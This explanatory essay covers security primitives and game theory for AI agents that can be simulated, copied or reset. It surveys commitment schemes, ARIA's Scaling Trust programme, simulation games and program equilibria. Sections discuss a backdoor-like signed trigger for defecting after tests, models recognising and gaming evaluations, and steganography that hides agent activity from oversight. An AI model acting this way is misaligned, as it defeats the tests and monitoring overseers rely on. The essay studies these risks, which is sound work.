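# Security primitives for AI agents that can be simulated, bound by commitments, copied and modified

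## What security models assume about the parties

A security primitive is a building block with a stated guarantee that engineers use to build larger protocols. One example is the digital signature. A phone installs a software update only after checking the maker's signature. Most primitives come from cryptography, where researchers work out what a dishonest party can do. Game theorists study many of the same situations but ask what a self-interested party would want to do.

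Both fields speak of "parties", usually with a person or a firm in mind. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on somebody's behalf, and most are now large language models with access to tools. Whoever holds a program's files can copy it, run it in private, stop it and restart it from an earlier point, or edit it. Nobody can do any of these things to a person, and many familiar guarantees depend on that.

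### Envelopes and signatures

A commitment scheme lets Alice fix a value now, keep it secret, and later reveal it with proof that she has not changed it. She takes her message m and a long random string r and publishes c = H(m, r), where H is a public hash function whose output looks random and for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. To open the commitment, she publishes m and r, and anyone can recompute c. The scheme is *hiding* if c gives Bob no usable information about m before the opening. It is *binding* if Alice cannot find another message and string that produce the same c. Without the random string, Bob could work out whether m was "yes" or "no" by hashing both words and comparing the results with c.

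In any scheme, at least one of the two guarantees depends on a limit to one party's computing power. If c carried no information about m, it could also be opened to other messages, and an Alice with unlimited computing power could find such an opening.

Alice and Bob can use the scheme to toss a coin over the telephone. Alice commits to a bit, Bob names a bit aloud, Alice opens hers, and Bob wins if the two match. Hiding stops Bob from learning Alice's bit before he names his, and binding stops Alice from changing hers once she has heard him. But Alice can still hang up instead of opening her commitment if she has lost. A commitment scheme ties her only to a piece of information. A *credible commitment*, in the economist's sense, restricts one's own future actions in a way that others can verify and one cannot undo, and it is much harder to achieve.

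For a digital signature, Alice generates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. She signs a message with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The standard definition of security assumes that the attacker has the public key and can get Alice's signature on as many messages of his choice as he likes. The scheme is secure if he still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on any new message. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the secret key signed the message. Concluding that Alice signed it also requires assuming that only she has the key.

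### The ideal trusted party

Cryptographers show that a whole protocol is secure by comparing it with an imaginary arrangement in which a perfectly honest outsider, called the trusted party, does the job. Checking the protocol against a list of known attacks is not enough, since an attacker may find a new one. Suppose two firms want to learn which of them has made the higher offer without disclosing the offers. In the imaginary arrangement, each firm privately gives its number to the trusted party, who announces only the name of the higher bidder. In reality, the firms have only each other and a channel for messages. Their protocol is secure if an attacker in the imaginary arrangement could achieve everything that an attacker can achieve in the real one.

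More precisely, for every efficient attacker A on the real protocol, there must be an efficient attacker S in the ideal arrangement such that no efficient test can tell the two results apart. A result is the attacker's output together with the outputs of the honest parties. Because the comparison includes the honest outputs, the definition covers wrong answers as well as leaks. Cryptographers call S a simulator, which is confusing here because *simulation* between agents means running another agent, or a faithful copy of it, to learn what it will do before acting.

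Under this comparison, anything that can also happen in the ideal arrangement does not count as a breach. For example, a firm can lie to the trusted party about its number, and a firm that offered 100 and lost learns that its rival offered more than 100.

The trusted party closely resembles what game theorists call a *mediator*, an intermediary that takes private inputs from the parties and acts or answers by a fixed rule. Cryptography can often replace the mediator. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved in 1987 that, under standard assumptions, parties can compute any efficiently computable function of their private inputs just by exchanging messages, provided most of them are honest. Without an honest majority, a dishonest party may be able to get its own result and then quit before the others get theirs.

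### Games, commitment and memory

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

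| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and both players get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

In many games, a player does better by moving first and being unable to take the move back. For example, a supplier chooses the grade of a product while a buyer chooses the size of the order. The supplier's payoff is listed first.

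| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap grade** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Good grade** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

The supplier earns more from the cheap grade whether the buyer orders a lot or a little. The buyer can see this and orders little, so the supplier gets 2. If the supplier can bind itself to the good grade before the buyer chooses, the buyer orders a lot and the supplier gets 3. Merely announcing the good grade would gain the supplier nothing, because it would earn 4 by switching back to the cheap grade once the large order was in. To get the higher payoff, the supplier must be unable to switch, and the buyer must be able to see that.

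In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can benefit from binding itself to a rule, but not from binding itself to a single action. A player who is bound to cooperate gets 0, because the other player's best reply is to defect. If the player is instead bound to the rule "I cooperate if you do, otherwise I defect", the other player gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so cooperates. But the players move at the same time, so a person could follow this rule only with some way of knowing in advance what the other player will do.

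A player has *perfect recall* if it never forgets what it once knew or did. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that such a player loses nothing by randomizing separately at each decision instead of choosing a complete plan at random beforehand. Without perfect recall, this equivalence can fail. Piccione and Rubinstein gave an example in 1997 in which a driver gets home (payoff 4) by taking the second exit from a motorway. Taking the first exit pays 0, and missing both means a night in a hotel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and the driver cannot remember whether one has already gone by. The only complete plans are therefore "always exit", worth 0, and "never exit", worth 1, so choosing between them at random yields at most 1. A driver who instead continues with probability p at each exit expects 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches 4/3 at p = 2/3. Human players are rarely in this driver's position, but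 a program is whenever its operator wipes its memory between two decisions.

### What a human party is like

The *human-party model* treats each party as a single continuing individual whose internal state no one else can read, run, copy or reset. It makes five assumptions, which authors have seldom stated because nobody doubted them.

1. The party's state is private. A firm's true limit in a negotiation stays secret as long as its negotiator keeps quiet.
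2. The party exists once. A ballot with one vote each makes sense, and so does a promise to negotiate with nobody else.
3. Nobody can reset the party. A seller who has turned down ten probing offers remembers all ten, and draws conclusions about the buyer.
4. Nobody else can run the party. The buyer cannot try a thousand prices on a duplicate of the seller before naming the one that counts.
5. The party cannot rewrite its dispositions at will. Ten years of honest dealing are evidence about next year. By the same token, a person cannot become somebody who carries out ruinous threats just because it would be useful to be known as one.

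People fit the model only roughly. Longtime colleagues predict each other well, some assistants take bribes, and people change. But such prediction, bribery and change are slow, costly or unreliable, and protocols that ignore them mostly work.

Formal cryptography does not contain these assumptions. Its definitions already treat a party as a machine, an algorithm that receives and sends messages, and some of the central proofs rely on this. For example, under the usual definition, a party *knows* a secret if an efficient procedure could extract the secret by running the party, returning it to an earlier state and running it again with a different question. Proofs routinely use this technique, called rewinding, and researchers have also studied protocols that stay secure when a real attacker can rewind a party. An ordinary party is protected because its actual counterpart cannot rewind it.

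Assumptions that a party is human mostly enter later, when somebody deploys the protocol. The deployer assumes that each party runs on a device its owner controls, that every session starts with fresh randomness, and that nobody saves a copy of the state between two messages. These assumptions are reasonable for a person with a laptop, but for an agent on a rented server, each one depends on whoever runs the server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI can help each other, lists further, similar doubts: a user may not trust that the program reflects the user's intention, that it is working on the right inputs, or that the output came from that program. Trusted hardware can address some of these doubts.

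In game theory, the rules of the game include the assumptions about the players. For example, "the players move simultaneously" means that neither can learn the other's move before choosing its own. If one player can simulate the other beforehand, they are playing a different game, even though the payoffs are the same.

### ARIA's question

A British public funding body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has made a research programme of this. The second version of its programme thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), dated 10 February, gives the name "AI advantage" to secure interactions that agents could engage in and that people or traditional software could not. It lists five sources of the advantage:

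- black-box access, which means seeing another agent's inputs and outputs but not its code;
- white-box access, which means seeing the code and so being able to simulate the agent;
- credible commitments, with verifiable erasure of memory, a change of one's own goal and a reduction of one's own options as examples;
- steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking ones;
- the ability to generate security protocols independently.

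ARIA asks when capabilities such as credible commitments, simulation access and self-modification "provably expand the space of achievable outcomes." It also asks whether any protocols provably require agents as participants.

The demand for proof was new in version 2 of ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. The corresponding passage in the first version, from November 2025, asked more loosely whether agents have security primitives of their own and whether some protocols would be possible only with agents. It also named cloning and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The first version had "Agentic Game Theory" as one of three main lines of fundamental research, but version 2 dropped it as a core pillar and moved the text to an appendix. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because that text dealt mainly with using machine learning to find good strategies, on the model of AlphaFold 2, the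 program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Both versions put the questions about commitment and simulation under another heading, Formal AI Security. Still, "achievable outcomes" is a concept from game theory, which is no longer a core pillar of the programme.

The awards so far have gone to other work. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) described a £49.8 million programme, with AI advantage as one of three areas of interest within Formal AI Security. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects on tools, including automated protocol design, the auditing of cryptographic protocols and watermarks in robot movements. ARIA has started its theory work with two teams. One is investigating whether confidentiality can be a built-in property of AI, and the other works on "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA's short description of the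 two mentions neither simulation between agents nor self-modification. New teams can join each quarter. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme page also announces a public competition, the Arena, for early 2027. A competition can show that agents perform well, but not that people could never have done the same.

The award closest to the question is a £2.4 million grant to the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), announced in November 2026. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* hypothesizes that agents with cryptographic proofs will reach agreements where humans, or AI without cryptography, would not. In its example, a supplier's agent makes claims about production, emissions and finances to a manufacturer it has never dealt with, and would prove them without disclosing the confidential records. That would be useful, but two firms run entirely by people could exchange the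 same proofs, and CCTI's complaint about today's human auditors is that they are too slow and too expensive for agents negotiating at scale.

### Two tests

ARIA counts as a success any interaction that was "previously too expensive or impossible", without separating interactions that agents make cheaper from those they make possible for the first time. Two of its own examples show the difference. In one, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a small fee for the pollution it brings into their street. People could strike that bargain too, but the fee would rarely be worth the time spent negotiating. In the other, a lender's agent looks at a borrower's finances and afterwards proves that it has kept nothing, which a human loan officer could not do however much time and money the bank spent.

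A first test for each capability is therefore whether it enlarges the set of achievable outcomes. For a given game, the test compares the payoff combinations that some equilibrium produces when the players fit the human-party model with those that some equilibrium produces once the capability is added. The capability passes if the second set contains a combination that the first does not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, the first set contains only (1, 1), so anything that makes (3, 3) an equilibrium outcome passes. Reaching the same outcomes faster or with fewer resources does not count. The result depends on what help the human players have, since a mediator may enlarge their set as well. A larger set is not always better, because some added outcomes may be bad for one of the players or for people outside the game.

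The other test is whether the capability removes an assumption that an existing guarantee depends on. The two tests need separate answers because one capability can pass both. For example, ARIA's list of advantages includes steganography as a way to conceal what agents are doing from oversight. It gives the agents a new option and takes a safeguard away from their supervisors.

The telephone coin toss shows how the second test works. Suppose Alice is now an agent running on a server that Bob controls. She commits to her bit, Bob names his, and she opens the commitment. The bits do not match, so Bob has lost. He then restores the copy of her state that he saved just after she committed, names the other bit, and wins. The commitment is still hiding and binding, and Bob did not break the hash function, but the toss is fair only if nobody can reset Alice.

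## When one agent can simulate the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) shows how a two-player game changes when one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other.

### The simulation game

Any game in which two players move at the same time can be extended by giving one of them, the *simulator*, an extra option. The simulator can pay a fee c to learn which action the other player will take, and then play its best reply. Its payoff is whatever that reply earns, minus c. The fee might cover computing time or the wages of a programmer who sets up the test. The other player knows the fee and knows that a simulation is possible, but cannot find out whether one has taken place.

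This definition favors the simulator by assuming that simulations are never wrong and reveal even the outcome of the other player's random choices. But it also assumes that the simulator, after simulating, always chooses the reply with the highest payoff for itself, so it cannot threaten to punish the other player when doing so would lower its own payoff.

### A trust game

Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. She could hand it to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed the assistant to defect by pretending to malfunction and siphoning off the full $150,000. Simulating the assistant first costs Alice $7,000. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

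| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate, then decide** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, Alice walks away in every equilibrium and both agents get nothing. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Trusting Bobble is worth 25(1 − d) − 100d to Alice, which is negative once d exceeds 1/5. Bobble earns more by defecting whenever Alice trusts, so d is at least 1/5 in every equilibrium.

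The bottom row makes a deal possible, but Alice would not simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the fee by trusting blindly. If she always trusted blindly, Bobble would defect. So both have to randomize, and a player will randomize only between options that give it the same expected payoff.

If Bobble defects with probability d, trusting blindly is worth 25(1 − d) − 100d to Alice and simulating is worth 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects with probability 7/100. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating, whether Alice simulates or not. It gets 150 from defecting if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If t is the probability that Alice trusts blindly, cooperating and defecting are worth the same to Bobble when 150t = 25. Alice therefore trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6.

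Her expected gain is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and Bobble's is 25. The assistant invests the money honestly 93% of the time. In just under 6% of cases, a simulation exposes the planned theft, and in a little over 1%, the theft succeeds.

Simulation allows an equilibrium in which both players gain, which the original game lacks. The bad outcome is still possible, though. If Bobble defects with a probability of 72% or more, Alice expects to lose more by simulating than she gains, so she walks away without simulating. Bobble then has no reason to defect less often.

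### What a simulation is worth

The *value of information* of a simulation is the simulator's expected payoff if it could see the other player's action for free, minus its best expected payoff without seeing it. When d is below 1/5, Alice would trust the assistant without simulating it, so a simulation saves her 100 each time the assistant was going to defect. The value of the simulation is therefore 100d, which equals the fee of 7 in the equilibrium.

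Whenever the simulator simulates only some of the time, the information it gains must be worth exactly the fee. If the information were worth more, Alice would simulate every time, Bobble would stop defecting, and she would have nothing left to discover. If it were worth less, she would never simulate.

Alice doesn't simulate more often when the fee falls. Her rate of 5/6 has to keep Bobble indifferent between 25 for certain and a chance of 150, and neither payoff depends on the fee. At a fee of 1, she still simulates five times in six, but Bobble defects 1% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice's expected gain rises to 23.75. Bobble gets 25 at any fee between 0 and 20. Above 20, Alice would expect a loss, so the deal collapses. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Between a finite number of breakpoints in the fee, the simulator's strategy stays constant and the simulated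 player's changes linearly with the fee.

If somebody pays Alice to simulate, so that c is negative, simulating beats all her other options. Bobble then knows that she will see its choice before she replies. This puts Bobble in the same position as the supplier who can bind itself to the good grade before the buyer orders, although Bobble has bound itself to nothing, and its best choice is to cooperate every time. Such a subsidy may be hard to arrange because Alice would be tempted to take the money and simulate less carefully, as Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*.

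### Who gains and who loses

Simulation reliably helps both players when a lack of trust is the only obstacle between them. The 2023 paper formalises this condition as the *generalised trust game*, in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the player open to simulation could publicly bind itself to an action. Leaving aside games with certain ties in the payoffs, Kovařík and colleagues prove that every generalised trust game gains an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones, provided the simulation fee is low enough. The game between the supplier and the buyer is an example. When the fee c is below 1/2, it gains an equilibrium in which the buyer simulates half the time and the supplier delivers the cheap grade with probability c. The supplier then gets 3 instead of 2, and the buyer gets 2 − 2c instead of 1.

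Letting one player simulate the other does not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A simulator that predicts the other player will cooperate earns most by defecting, so the other player has no reason to cooperate. The players can do better only if the other player can also inspect how the simulator will respond, as in a program equilibrium.

Kovařík and colleagues credit the economist Felix Várdy with studying the same mathematical setting in 2004, when he asked what commitment is worth if a rival has to pay to observe it. A copy of an AI agent can show a decision before the original makes it, whereas between people there is often nothing to observe until the decision has been made.

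In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Suppose one player picks a number between 1 and 100 and the other wins by guessing it. Free simulation raises the guesser's chance of winning from 1% to 100%.

More surprisingly, the ability to simulate can hurt the simulator. In the following game the row player can simulate, and its payoff comes first.

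| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player earns more from Left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. But suppose the column player expects to be simulated. The row player would then answer Left with Down, which gives the column player 1, and Right with Up, which gives it 2. The column player therefore switches to Right, and the row player gets at most 1. Even when simulation is free and voluntary, this equilibrium, which is worse for the row player, exists alongside the old one. When simulation is subsidized, it is the only equilibrium. Similarly, in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other, a driver who is certain to look at the other's choice first has to swerve.

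Simulation hurts both players when their cooperation depends on a secret. In an example from the 2023 paper, two partners found a company and earn 100 each. One of them then locks the profit behind a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it, but with 456,976 possibilities a guess almost certainly leads to jail, at a payoff of −999, so nobody guesses. If the other partner can easily simulate the first one choosing a password, they can steal the profit for a payoff of 200. The first partner foresees this and never joins the company. The password relies on that partner's state being private, and simulation removes that privacy.

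In some games, both players also do best when the fee for simulating is above zero but not high enough to rule simulation out. Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether simulation will help is co-NP-hard in general, so a fast method that works for every game is unlikely to exist. But when the fee is low and there are no coincidences among the payoffs, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

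### Randomness that the simulator cannot predict

So far, Alice's simulation has revealed exactly what the assistant will do. If the assistant uses randomness that she cannot reproduce, she learns only the probability of each action. The 2024 paper calls this *mixed-strategy simulation*, unlike the *pure-strategy simulation* of the original model. Against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, pure-strategy simulation lets a player win every game, while mixed-strategy simulation gives no advantage.

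In the trust game, this difference destroys cooperation. Suppose Bobble intends to offer an assistant that always cooperates. It could instead offer one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after learning the rate. Bobble can keep lowering the rate to just above 80%, where trusting is still worth slightly more than nothing to Alice. The fee doesn't stop Bobble, because Alice has already paid it by then. But Alice can foresee this. If the best assistant she could find by simulating is worth almost nothing to her, she will never recover the fee, so she doesn't simulate, and without a simulation she walks away. In the paper's version, where each player gets 20 from cooperating, the critical rate is about 83%.

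Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation creates no equilibrium that both players prefer in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before making its own. The trust game is equivalent to such a game.

Alice does better if she can entrust the assistant with less without the assistant being able to tell. In the paper's example, full trust gives each side 20 if the assistant cooperates and loses Alice 100 if it doesn't, while partial trust gives each side 10 or loses her 25. If the assistant cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice switches to partial trust, which earns the assistant less, so it has a reason not to go below that rate. At 88%, full trust is worth almost 6 to her, enough to cover a simulation fee of 2. In equilibrium, she sometimes simulates the assistant and otherwise trusts it partially without simulating, and both sides profit.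 Simulating some of the time can also help when players need to agree on one of several projects as well as trust each other in it.

Unpredictable randomness helps the partners with the password. The thief learns from a simulation only that the password is random, so the company can go ahead. Bobble, however, would like to show that its assistant has no source of randomness that Alice cannot reproduce.

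### Making a faithful copy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every next token, and a pseudorandom generator picks one. The generator produces a fixed sequence from a starting number, the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) demonstrates with two copies of the small model GPT-2 that the same seed yields the same text if the model, the input and the sampling procedure also match. In principle, whoever knows the seed can carry out pure-strategy simulation.

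Hosted models' outputs are harder to reproduce. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though the model always took the most probable token, without random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces such differences to server load. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding affects the sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server handles together. Engineers can remove the effect with routines that keep the order fixed, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and type of processors also matter, and that in reasoning models a small early difference can grow into a different chain of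 thought.

Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when a provider and a verifier shared a seed. Their verifier checks each token against the provider's preceding text, so an error does not carry forward. A copy that writes its own continuation gets no such correction. If 2% of tokens mismatched independently, only about 13% of 100-token answers would match throughout. In practice, the mismatches are not independent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes 1,000 runs with identical seeds in which most tokens never varied and the differences were concentrated at a few "fork points", some with five or more continuations.

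Alice cares much more about whether the assistant takes her money than about how it words its report. An imperfect copy will usually make the same decision as the original when the decision is clear-cut, but in a close call a fork point may lead them to decide differently. Alice can run the copy many times and count how often it takes the money, but that gives her an estimate of the probabilities, which brings back the problems of mixed-strategy simulation.

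### Predicting without a copy

If Alice does not have the assistant's files, she can ask it what it would do, or have another model forecast its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such methods for twelve models on nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Each method's score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. The models' reports about themselves scored 0.04, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. A different model that read the target's record scored 0.28. The best predictor, at 0.53, was the average behaviour of the other models.

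Running the target model on newly written scenarios of the same general kind scored only 0.14. A simulation is thus informative about the situation the copy is in, and much less so about similar ones. Alice would need to simulate the assistant handling her own savings, on her own terms.

Game-playing studies also show how much a forecaster gains from inside information about its opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had GPT-5.4 play hide-and-seek against programs that adapt to their opponent. It chose the best reply in 66.7% of 54 decisions, and in 96.3% when the researchers gave it the opponent's current beliefs. An outside observer would have to infer those beliefs because they are part of the opponent's internal state.

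A model that predicts its opponent well may still fail to use the prediction. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), a model called Jev correctly predicted a rational opponent's action in 90% of small matrix games. But when it had to predict the opponent's action and choose its own in a single call, it played as if the opponent moved at random. Splitting the task into two calls raised its accuracy from 33% to 94% in the games designed to mislead.

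The errors can be serious over longer interactions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models forecast each other's moves in simulated nuclear crises, on an escalation ladder where 175 stands for nuclear posturing and 850 for a strategic nuclear threat. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be.

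### Recognising a simulation

In the simulation game, the assistant cannot tell whether it is being simulated. Suppose instead that it recognises a simulation with probability r and then cooperates, whatever Bobble has told it to do with real money, and that it never mistakes real play for a simulation. Even if Alice simulates every time, an assistant told to defect passes her check with probability r, which earns Bobble 150r on average, compared with 25 for honesty. Once r exceeds 1/6, Bobble does better by always defecting and Alice does better by walking away, however cheap the simulation is.

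A copy can recognise a simulation only if its input differs from what the original will receive. Alice can exactly reproduce a short written offer, but not a task that takes weeks and involves live prices and other people's messages. Bobble could also make recognition certain by instructing the assistant to defect only after receiving a message, signed with Bobble's secret key, confirming that the money has arrived. Alice cannot forge the signature, so none of her simulations would trigger the theft. A programmer might spot such a condition in ordinary code, but it is much harder to find in a language model's weights.

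*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a commercial precedent. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing, then rejected them after a firmware update that HP had programmed to take effect only months later.

The same paper calculates how well tests work against an agent that wants to misbehave. A company runs 1,000 tests, deploys the agent for 10,000 tasks if it passes them all, and scraps it otherwise. If the agent can always tell tests from real tasks, it passes every test and then misbehaves 10,000 times. If it can never tell them apart and remembers nothing between tasks, it is like the driver who cannot tell the motorway exits apart, and its best strategy is to misbehave with some fixed probability p. Its expected gain is proportional to (1 − p)^1000 × p, which is largest when p is about 1/1000.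 The agent then has about a 37% chance of passing, and if deployed it misbehaves about 10 times in 10,000 tasks. So the tests catch most such agents and also make the ones that pass misbehave less often. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) finds the same disciplining effect when the agent does not know how many times the simulator will test it.

Between these extremes, the result depends on whether the clues appear in real tasks or in tests. If real tasks often contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, as with Bobble's signed message, the agent can behave perfectly until it sees one and misbehave only then, so running more tests makes no difference. If tests are usually recognizable as tests, a task without clues is probably real, and the agent may risk misbehaving there. Some of those tasks will still be tests, so a longer series of tests is more likely to catch it.

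Current models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed twelve models transcripts of both and asked which were tests. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly.

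Models also notice unprompted that they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of six models, which compared a test of whether a model respects warnings with similar situations in real use. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. But they respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test. Their success depended on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A simulation can therefore also make an agent look worse than it is, and Alice might reject an honest assistant as a result.

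These rates are well above 1/6, but r counts only the cases in which the agent recognises a simulation and behaves better because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research finding that recognising a test, acting on that and controlling the reaction are separate abilities, and that reasoning models that say they are in a test mostly behave as they would have anyway. This may be changing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

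Alice also can't rely on the assistant to mention its suspicions. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. White-box access helps. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Alice could adjust her copy of the assistant in the same way, but it would then no longer be an exact copy, and she would have to trust that the adjustment had removed the suspicion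 and changed nothing else.

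## When both agents can read each other's code

One-sided simulation does not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players can do better if each delegates its decision to a program and the two programs can read each other's code before acting.

Each player in the game first submits a program. Each program then receives the other's source code as input and returns an action, and the players get the payoffs for those two actions. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004.

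### Programs that recognise their own copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own, character by character. If the two are identical, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. (Programmers have a standard technique, called quining, for giving a program access to its own text.)

Suppose both players submit this program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once. Letting programs read each other's code enlarges the set of achievable outcomes.

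*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits the economists Howard and McAfee with the program that recognises copies of itself, and Tennenholtz with seeing it as an equilibrium of the larger game. The method also works in other games, where a shared program can prescribe any pair of actions that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other could force on them, and punish a player who submits a different program. But two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so readable code does not guarantee a good outcome.

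Cooperation between copies is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a comment to the code, the other program defects, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Two players who write the same rule in different programming languages would also defect against each other. A player could list other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to judge each of them beforehand. Two agents that have never dealt with each other are unlikely to submit identical text.

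### Programs that look for a proof

A more flexible program would work out from the other program's code whether it is going to cooperate. The obvious method is to run that code, but if both programs do this naively, each waits for the other and neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot that looks for a mathematical proof instead. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, gave it a limit on the length of the proof, so that the search always ends. Their version is called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

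```
DupocBot(k), given the other program's code X:
    for every text T of at most k characters:
        if T is a valid proof that X cooperates with DupocBot(k):
            cooperate, and stop
    defect
```

A proof here is a list of statements in a formal language, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The axioms are those of ordinary arithmetic, which are enough to reason about programs because any program can be encoded as a number.

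DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it can find a short proof of that cooperation, and defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists.

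### Why two DupocBots cooperate

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Each proof seems to depend on the other without end, which would make both searches fail and both programs defect. When Critch and colleagues gave about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members around five minutes to discuss the question, about 95% predicted defection.

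The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if a proof system can prove the sentence "if statement M has a proof, then M is true", it can also prove M itself.

Let M be the statement "both programs cooperate", and suppose for now that there is no length limit. If M has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes M true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove M, so each program finds the proof and both cooperate.

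The proof of Löb's theorem shows how this circular reasoning can work. It uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then M is true." Logicians have a standard way of constructing such sentences.

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove what L states, namely that M is true if L has a proof. It can also check the proof of L, and so prove that L has a proof. Putting the two together gives a proof of M.
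2. The system can already prove that M is true if M has a proof. So if L has a proof, M is true.
3. That is exactly what L states, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of L.
4. Since L has a proof, M has one too, by step 1.

Neither program runs the other, so neither has to wait for the other. A single self-referential sentence replaces the endless chain in which the first program reasons about the second reasoning about the first. The same argument does not lead to mutual defection, because DupocBot acts on proofs of cooperation and ignores proofs of defection.

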